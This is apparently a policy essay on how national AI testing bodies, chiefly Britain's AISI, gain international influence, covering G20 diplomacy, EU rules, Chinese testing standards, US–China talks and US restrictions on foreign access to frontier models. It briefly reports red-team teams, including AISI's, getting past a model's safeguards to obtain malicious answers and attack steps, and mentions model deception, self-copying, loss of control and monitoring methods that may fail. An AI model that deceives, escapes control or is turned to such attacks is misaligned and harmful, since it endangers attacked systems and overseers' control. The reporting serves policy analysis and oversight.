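Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, and listed its ties with Washington, the EU, China, India and Brazil. In the same speech, he announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States. Both policies may make sense for Britain, but a Chinese official could fairly question the neutrality of a broker that develops military AI with one of the two main rivals.

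He also had competition from Norway and Finland, which had launched an appeal for international control of AI the day before. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed it. The United States was a bigger obstacle. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI.

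The G20 works by consensus, so a binding agreement over American objections is very unlikely. Broad principles are more realistic. In 2019 the G20 endorsed AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the first Trump administration accepted them. But those principles were general statements along the lines of "AI should be robust and safe", and did not specify how to test a model. Britain could secure similar principles in Manchester and still have no agreement on testing methods.

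The AI Security Institute (AISI) started on the technical part in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that the risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. It therefore calls for new technical practices and controls inside companies, as well as better tests before release. AISI wants to develop these with AI developers and experts from other governments, including the American centre. They would begin as best practice and could "later inform formal technical standards".

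The paper also says that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI had no power to mandate anything, and it had only just regained access to new American models. A paper that sounded like a draft law might have made companies less willing to show AISI their internal work, which it needs to see to write good advice. The disclaimer also made the paper easier for the US government to tolerate.

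If Parliament legislates, as Narayan said the same day it would wherever necessary, AISI's best-practice advice will be the obvious text to start from. Developers know this, so some may argue over the voluntary advice as hard as they would over a bill.

### Influence through shared evidence

Governments that disagree about rules may still accept the same facts. The International AI Safety Report is meant to provide those facts. The countries at Bletchley commissioned it, and Bengio leads it. It summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known protections work, but makes no policy recommendations. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from people nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China. A second edition followed in February 2026.

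This restraint helps explain why so many governments could take part, but it also limits the report's effect, because governments can share evidence without agreeing on policy. The first edition came out less than two weeks before a summit in Paris, where about 60 countries signed a declaration on AI. The United States refused to sign, and so did Britain, even though it housed the report's staff. Britain complained that the declaration didn't adequately address national security.

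The report may have had more effect through the people who wrote it. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. No one can say how much of the code came from the report and how much he would have argued for anyway.

Britain also publishes its own evidence. The UK government says that AISI's report on trends in frontier AI feeds into its work with international counterparts. That report can come out faster than one that 30 governments review, but a single government chose its contents.

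Singapore has also used shared evidence, on a smaller budget. In May 2026 it brought scientists together to discuss priorities for safety research. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14 people, including four from universities or laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai and several well-known researchers from North America. The members took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government. But few governments could have assembled that committee, and the list of priorities now carries Singapore's name.

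### Expertise or market size

Expertise mostly influences people who already want to do a job well. METR adopted Inspect without any pressure, but excellent software from AISI will not persuade a developer that sees testing as a nuisance. A large market also influences reluctant companies, because they lose customers if they ignore its rules, but it does not ensure that the rules are good. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu expressed concern that the AI Office lacked people who could follow the latest research, and that the best candidates would go to AISI, which paid better and recruited in person in California.

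The EU's code asks developers of the most capable models for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which it defines as going beyond ordinary best practice. If Britain's AISI develops the best way to test for a danger, the EU's AI Office can reasonably expect companies to know about it. A British method could then acquire legal weight in 27 countries, although Britain has no vote in any EU institution. This may be a faster route to influence for AISI than the G20.

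The drawback for Britain is that the EU would decide how to apply the method and could change it. Britain would also get little public credit. A government that mainly wants safer models should not mind, but one that wants visible leadership might.

The United States has both a huge market and NIST's expertise, which together could give it more influence than either would alone. So far, the secrecy of its testing framework and its stated aim of dominating standards have probably made its approach less appealing to other countries.

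### Do early standards freeze weak methods?

In 2024 the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, described the science of measuring AI safety as still immature. Much has improved since, but methods still go out of date quickly. A standard based on the Network's July 2025 exercise could reasonably have capped the computing budget at 2.5 million tokens. Nine months later AISI was using 40 times as much, and even that was too little for the best model.

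Safety procedures can become just as outdated. If other countries had adopted AISI's early practice of allowing open internet access in hacking tests as a formal standard, they might still be following it, even though AISI tightened its own controls after the July incident.

The science is even less developed in some of the areas where advice is most urgent. The AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, that many techniques for monitoring what an AI system is doing are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could stop working as AI develops.

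Waiting to set standards is also risky, because companies are releasing models now. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* suggests agreeing on basic safeguards today and strengthening them as models become more capable. This is sensible if someone does strengthen them later. A standard could help by specifying what testers must report, such as the model version, the budget and the number of attempts, while leaving them free to improve the test, and any number it sets should have an expiry date.

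The EU's "state-of-the-art" wording avoids the problem in another way, because its requirements rise as the field advances. But the wording is vague, so developers cannot be sure in advance that they comply, and whoever decides what counts as the state of the art gains a lot of power.

### Do standards favour their authors' companies?

Standards can favor some countries' companies over others, even when the people who write them mean well. For example, a rule might require developers to monitor customers for signs of hacking. A company that sells access to a closed model can do this on its own servers, but a developer of open-weight models cannot, because its users run the model themselves. The rule may be justified, since unmonitored models are riskier, but it would also benefit OpenAI and Anthropic and hurt their Chinese competitors.

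The companies are also helping to write the rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for global standards and common measurements, and said in a separate section that the United States should lead.

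In October the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Foreign developers may wonder whether a standard that American companies negotiated with their own government will suit anyone else.

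Governments cannot simply exclude AI companies, which know more about their models than any official does. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should build on practices industry has already developed, while keeping authority over the requirements. Microsoft would benefit from rules that resemble what it already does, but it also wants mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, which would bind Microsoft as well.

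Britain has a commercial reason to promote Inspect as the industry standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that British testing firms would then have a distinct advantage, because they could hire people who already know the software and work with the team that improves it. This advantage is fairly harmless while the code is free and foreign firms can learn it too. It would become a problem if a standard required Inspect by name, or if only firms with a British certificate could do the tests. A fairer standard would specify what a test has to show and let competent firms in any country use different software to show it.

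Europe's experience suggests that home companies do not always feel favoured. In July 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral's chief executive was one of them, though Mistral later signed the code.

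## Dealing with rivals and with countries that have no testing body

British and American testers can compare results because their governments are allies. China's testers work for a rival, and most other countries have no testers. To have influence beyond its country's allies, a testing body has to offer something that a suspicious or inexperienced government can use.

### What technical experts add to a negotiation

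In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. They then agreed on rules for checking compliance, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

Negotiators on AI still have to agree on definitions. The American definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that nobody instructed. If an agreement with China copied it, Beijing would not have to warn Washington about a gang attacking hospitals with a Chinese model, because the gang had instructed the model to do so. Someone who runs hacking tests is more likely than a trade negotiator to notice this gap.

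An alert system can do more harm than good if its terms are vague about which incidents must be reported. Suppose an AI agent on a Chinese server breaks into an American bank, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Beijing to send an alert after 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 10% of attacks. An alert would raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Silence would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, even if Chinese officials had only thought the incident too small to report.

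Experts can also work out which promises anyone can check. Suppose both countries promised not to publish the weights of any model that can complete a particular cyber range. Either country could download the other's published models and test them on that range. If a model succeeded in 10% of independent attempts, 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. At $85 an attempt, which is what AISI paid to run Claude Opus on one of its ranges, the test would cost less than $1,900. It would come too late to recall the model, but it would show whether the other country had kept its promise. A similar promise about closed models would be much harder to check, because neither country is likely to give the other's testers access to its companies' servers.

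Training builds influence more slowly. An official who learns to test models with British software will probably keep using it, and will know who to call in London when a result looks odd.

### What is safe to share with a rival

A good test is also good training material, because developers improve a model by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts automatically and rewarding success. If AISI gave a Chinese developer 500 private hacking tasks with automatic scoring, the developer could use them to teach its next model to hack. Advice on elicitation carries a similar risk, because the tools and prompts that bring out a model's full ability in a test can do the same in an attack.

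In 2025 Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without spreading dangerous abilities or secrets. They thought shared protocols and ways of verifying promises might be suitable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The table applies the same reasoning to the work of a testing body.

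| Topic | What a rival could gain | Share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents; what a test report should include | Almost nothing | Yes |
| How many attempts a finding needs | Slightly better tests | Yes |
| How to isolate a model during a test | Fewer accidents, which helps everyone | Yes, without details of one's own network |
| How to check a promise | Some idea of what the other side can detect | After a security review |
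| Prompts and tools that bring out hacking ability | More capable attackers | No |
| Private tasks in hacking or biology | Training material | No |

Some testing tools and guidance are already public. A Chinese laboratory can download Inspect and read AISI's Engineering Playbook, so refusing to discuss them with Chinese officials would not protect any secrets.

Cooperation can break down even when it is limited to harmless subjects. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on arms control and on guarding nuclear material. The programme collapsed amid accusations that China had stolen American weapon designs.

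### How China tests models at home

China has a compulsory test with a pass mark, which Britain and the United States lack. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register any AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2024, they had registered 302 services with the national internet regulator.

A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks and requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything.

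Most of the 31 risks concern chatbot output, including political content that the Communist Party forbids, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. The standard includes only a request that companies pay attention to dangers such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons. A model could therefore pass and still be very good at hacking, so a foreign government can learn little from registration about the dangers that AISI tests for.

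Chinese officials have since given those dangers more attention. In September 2025 a revised national framework for AI safety discussed loss of control and the misuse of open-weight models. Among developers, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies made similar commitments at home that December. But such promises may achieve little when nobody enforces them. Z.ai, for example, later released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic found easy to get past.

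The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is the closest Chinese equivalent to AISI. It links institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that year that the association's main role was to represent China abroad, and that testing models for the government was at most a secondary one. Foreign institutes can discuss test methods with the association, but China's internet regulator decides which services reach the Chinese public.

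### What China offers other countries

The word "development" in the association's name reflects Chinese diplomats' argument that unequal access to AI is itself a problem that international rules should address. This argument appeals to governments with few chips and no leading AI company.

China has presented this position in several steps:

- October 2023: Its Global AI Governance Initiative called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others.
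- July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, with more than 140 co-sponsors.
- September 2024: China promised ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025.
- July 2025: Its Global AI Governance Action Plan set out 13 areas for cooperation, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

The Action Plan came out three days after President Trump's AI plan, which aimed at American dominance. It covers safety, including shared work on testing, threat information and emergency responses, but gives at least as much space to computing power, data, open-source software and training. It treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance, where developing countries have more votes than in a group of testing bodies.

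Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement for the new organisation, WAICO, on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, none of which belongs to the Network, and the UN secretary-general attended. Asia Times (2026) reports that China had won AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, presumably the other signatories.

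WAICO's broad stated aims are international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no laboratory, common tests or duties for developers. WAICO could spread Chinese methods if it trained officials to use Chinese tests, or if its members accepted Chinese registration as proof that a model was safe. Until one of these happens, the number of signatures is mainly a measure of China's diplomatic reach.

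### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint result. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

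AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Sinica Podcast's *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit* suggests that Anthropic's preview of Mythos had increased the White House's interest. China announced an AI dialogue after the summit, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

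On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion left out American export controls on chips. Days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the two sides promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House announced that they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text still calls it AI. If the two sides cannot agree on a name, they will probably find it harder to define a serious incident.

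The November talks in Shenzhen produced larger claims and less paper.

| 2026 | Subject | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements from both governments |
| September | A channel for reporting incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| 10 November | Exchanging good practice for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech; not in China's public summary |
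| 19 November | "Guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks, without details |
| 20 November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent on television; in no written statement after the talks |

The last item would be the most important if it were firm. Bessent described it to CNBC after returning from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Involving humans in a system's decisions could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched it on. The 2024 nuclear statement covered much less, but China confirmed it in writing.

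In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's opposition doesn't rule out a bilateral alert system, since that would not be a global rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) adds that Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

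### Do the testing bodies take part?

There is no public evidence that they do. Bessent has led for the United States, and China's commerce ministry placed the first AI discussion within the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. By 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. In October, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry told him to ask the responsible department.

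CAISI may be advising Bessent privately, but the exchange where its staff would be most useful, on testing before release, appears only in the American account. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected this exchange to cover "best practices", which could mean anything from sharing a reading list to running a joint experiment.

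People on the Chinese side have similar ideas. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed agreeing first on how to grade risks, then on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do when a country fails to report one. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Testers would have to help answer most of these questions.

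A modest first step would be for CAISSI and the Chinese association to separately classify the same 20 past incidents and compare their answers. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on South Korean banks with a DeepSeek model would be good cases to include. The exercise would reveal no secrets, and negotiators could see from each disagreement which term they still had to define. They may be able to agree on the exercise as early as December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

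### Singapore as a meeting place

Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, belongs to the Network and builds no frontier models that either would see as a threat. American and Chinese researchers can meet there without either side hosting. The first Singapore Consensus on research priorities, in 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

Because the researchers do not speak for their governments, they can discuss a problem before their governments have an official position on it. Singapore's influence comes mostly from choosing the guests and the agenda for these meetings. It would be hard to prove that the American and Chinese negotiators used anything from them.

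Singapore also works with countries that have less capacity. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* credits Singapore with leading the launch of a guide to AI governance for ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states. In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda published an AI playbook for small states. Such states may find advice from another small state easier to follow than a plan that assumes a staff of 200.

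### India and the summit in New Delhi

India signed the Bletchley declaration and joined the ministerial statement in Seoul before it had an institute. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued in 2024 that setting up an institute would keep India in these international talks, help it resist burdensome regulation and make its rules compatible with those of foreign markets. The government announced an institute in January 2025.

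India gained more attention by hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in the Bletchley series held in a developing country. The name reflected a change in subject, as the hosts put more weight on computing power, local languages and public services than on catastrophic risks. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States and China, but it was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

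India changed what other governments discussed, at least for a week, mainly through its size and its role as host, much as Britain had used Bletchley to promote safety policies. A stronger institute could help India turn the interest in local languages into tests that developers run.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

Most countries did not belong to the groups that wrote the early rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

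In August 2025 the General Assembly responded by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue open to all member states. The panel summarises research on non-military AI and does not tell governments what to do. It has no laboratory and cannot require companies to hand over models, so it will depend on what companies and testing bodies publish. CAISSI's pause on reports about American models leaves the panel with less evidence too.

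In February 2026 the assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition will not stop the experts from writing reports, but it gives American developers less reason to help them. The dialogue, which the assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, gives poorer states a place to make demands, but they still have no way to check a company's answer.

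### What countries without testers want, and what they get

Developing countries mostly ask for computing power they can afford, training, data and models in their own languages, and a say in the rules. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy includes all of these in some form. Few governments make a cyber range their top priority, because many still struggle to retain skilled engineers or maintain a reliable electricity supply.

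Countries with no testing body need some of what testers know. The Network's language tests, for example, give Tanzania's government reason not to rely on results from tests in English for a model that its citizens will use in Swahili.

Countries with no testing body get free software, published reports and places on training courses. They can download Chinese open-weight models and use American ones through companies' public services. They rarely get a warning before everyone else, and no published scheme gives them early access to a frontier model. Even Kenya, a member of the Network, has had no public role in testing an unreleased model.

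Britain could offer more at little cost. Repeating its £13,000 code-scanning trial on the same scale in ten countries would cost £130,000 in model usage, or about 0.2% of AISI's yearly budget, plus staff time. If British officials ran the scans, host governments would have to trust them with a list of their weak points, so training local teams and letting them keep the results would be better. A ministry that repaired its systems this way would have changed its behaviour because of a foreign testing body, which is stronger evidence of influence than signing a document in Shanghai or New Delhi.

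### Does talk of safety protect the leaders?

Many people in developing countries are suspicious that rich states began warning about the dangers of AI just as others began to catch up. The suspicion has some basis. The countries that warn about powerful models also control the best chips, and rules against open weights would restrict the models that poorer countries can most easily afford and adapt. A costly test that would only inconvenience OpenAI could put a start-up in Lagos out of business. Digital Watch also reports the criticism that a narrow focus on safety neglects economic disruption and inequality, which may worry a finance minister in Dhaka more than rogue AI agents do.

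Chinese commentators make a similar argument about the bilateral talks. According to Asia Times, they think Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would keep tightening controls regardless. The chip restrictions before the Shenzhen meeting probably seemed to prove them right.

The dangers are real no matter who points them out. A criminal with a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could target a hospital in Lagos as easily as one in Leeds. Poorer countries would probably suffer more, because they have older equipment and fewer people to repair it. AISI has also published alarming results about the leading American models, which suggests it is not trying to protect their makers. A sensible threshold would exempt most start-ups, since very few companies can build a model that comes near it.

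This reply is more convincing for published warnings, which help everyone who reads them, than for the head start that trusted partners get, which mainly helps Americans. The suspicion will also be hard to answer while CAISI publishes reports only on Chinese models.

China may soon face the same charge. The House committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would withhold them from the countries it promised an equal chance to develop AI.

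## Keeping access when the models belong to another country

Most governments that test frontier models depend on companies in the United States or China. Testers can download Chinese open-weight models without permission. For closed American models, they need the consent of a company that has to obey the US government. AISI's access agreements are with the developers, so they don't oblige the US government to preserve Britain's access.

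The US government can cut off a foreign testing body by ordering a company to stop sharing a model, asking the company to wait, or keeping the body off a list of approved users. This power can create pressure without any threat, because a British minister who wants AISI to see next month's model has a reason to postpone a bill that American companies dislike. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a lawyer, Preston Byrne, who suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Byrne was speaking for himself, and no public evidence shows that the US government set such a condition in 2026.

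### The June ban on foreign users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw both from every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

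The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then tested several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and that they found the same flaws. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

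AISI had also found a way past the safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, announced on 9 June that his colleagues had got malicious answers out of Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish whether the finding influenced the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's account mentions only the Amazon report. Still, a foreign tester that publicises a flaw now has to consider that the US government might respond by cutting off foreign access to the model, including the tester's own.

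The order surprised lawyers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Export specialists told Reuters that the legal basis was shaky because customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. The order worked anyway because Anthropic complied at once.

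The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. British hospitals and financial firms had lost a tool they were already using. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials expected to relax the ban for all countries or for none.

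The US government eased its controls for all countries, but for Americans first. On 26 June it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. None of these promises covered a foreign testing body. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

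Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their testing bodies does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI, such as a global financial crash. Excluding them also leaves governments with less shared evidence when they need to respond together.

### From a ban to a queue

The administration soon found less public ways to control access. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

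On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Constantin notes that the report relied on two unnamed people. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an unnamed administration official, who replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". If CNBC's sources were right, the White House could deny a foreign bank or testing body access to a model without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

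AISI's own access seemed secure that month. It was testing Mythos 5, and around the end of July Narayan told Reuters that AISI saw almost every frontier model before release.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that unnamed British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic gave no reason. It had announced only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them foreign.

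The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior official, both unnamed. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

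The report came at an awkward time for Britain. Trump had met Burnham in New York two days earlier. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a good reason to give American defenders a model early, but a weaker reason to make British testers wait, because AISI is very unlikely to attack American networks. AISI could leak a model or lose control of one, but the official did not mention either risk.

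The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, and AISI saw GPT-6 Astra before release too. Both statements can be true if American agencies went first each time and finished early. But a rule about who goes first can end AISI's pre-release access without forbidding it, because the American tests can use up the time before launch. Suppose a model is ready 30 days before launch and AISI needs ten days. If the Americans take 20 days, AISI still has its ten. If they take 26, it has four, and if they take all 30, it can't start until release day.

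### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI may have been cut off for longer, since Mythos 5.1 came out 40 days before the reversal became public.

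*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) and the Russian newspaper Kommersant both give the White House's request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released that model more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. Officials may have asked the company earlier in private, or Anthropic may have guessed what they wanted. A guess would be worse for Britain, because a company that withholds a model without being asked may do so again after Washington has dropped its request.

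Nobody in the US government has publicly explained the change, and neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan. The American agencies may also have just finished their review. Reuters saw a softer attitude to international safety work, and noted that the White House's AI task force had begun demanding incident reports two days earlier. A softer attitude would be a marked change, because Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

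Britain did not visibly trade away its plans for regulation, because the day after The Telegraph's report Narayan promised to legislate where necessary. But nobody outside the two governments knows what he offered in private.

### What other allies got

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three kinds of access to a model: for governments that assess it, for independent evaluators, and for defenders who use it to repair their own systems. AISI mainly wants the first kind, so that it can assess models before release. Most of the access other allies received was of the third kind, for cyber defence.

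| | Known access in 2026 | Main use | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before general release; Mythos 5 by July; not Mythos 5.1 before launch | Testing by AISI | Voluntary agreements, and Washington's tolerance |
| EU | GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra and, from September, Mythos 5; not Mythos 5.1 at that point | Testing by ENISA, its cybersecurity agency | Long negotiations with Anthropic |
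| Japan | Mythos, from June | Cyber defence by the government and banks | Anthropic's offer, after talks with the US Treasury |
| Canada | None known for its testing body | – | – |

The EU had to wait longest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, citing unnamed people, that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how to secure the access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that it was unclear how much access the American company could have to EU systems when European bodies used its model. The June ban then interrupted the process. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI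 had been quicker, and ENISA already had its GPT-5.6-Cyber model, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

The threat of legal enforcement may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos, as may the end of the ban, but there is no sign that the Commission made a formal demand. Earlier in the year a Commission spokesperson had said that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act, from August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA's tests began 39 days after those powers took effect. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* quotes the same spokesperson crediting "constructive collaboration" for the result.

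Japan's banks took a more direct route, discussing access to Anthropic's Mythos model with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He met the country's three largest banks in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Nikkei newspaper reported that Bessent had probably told the banks they would get it, according to Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Japanese government and several of the country's financial institutions were among them, Japan's finance minister said in Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

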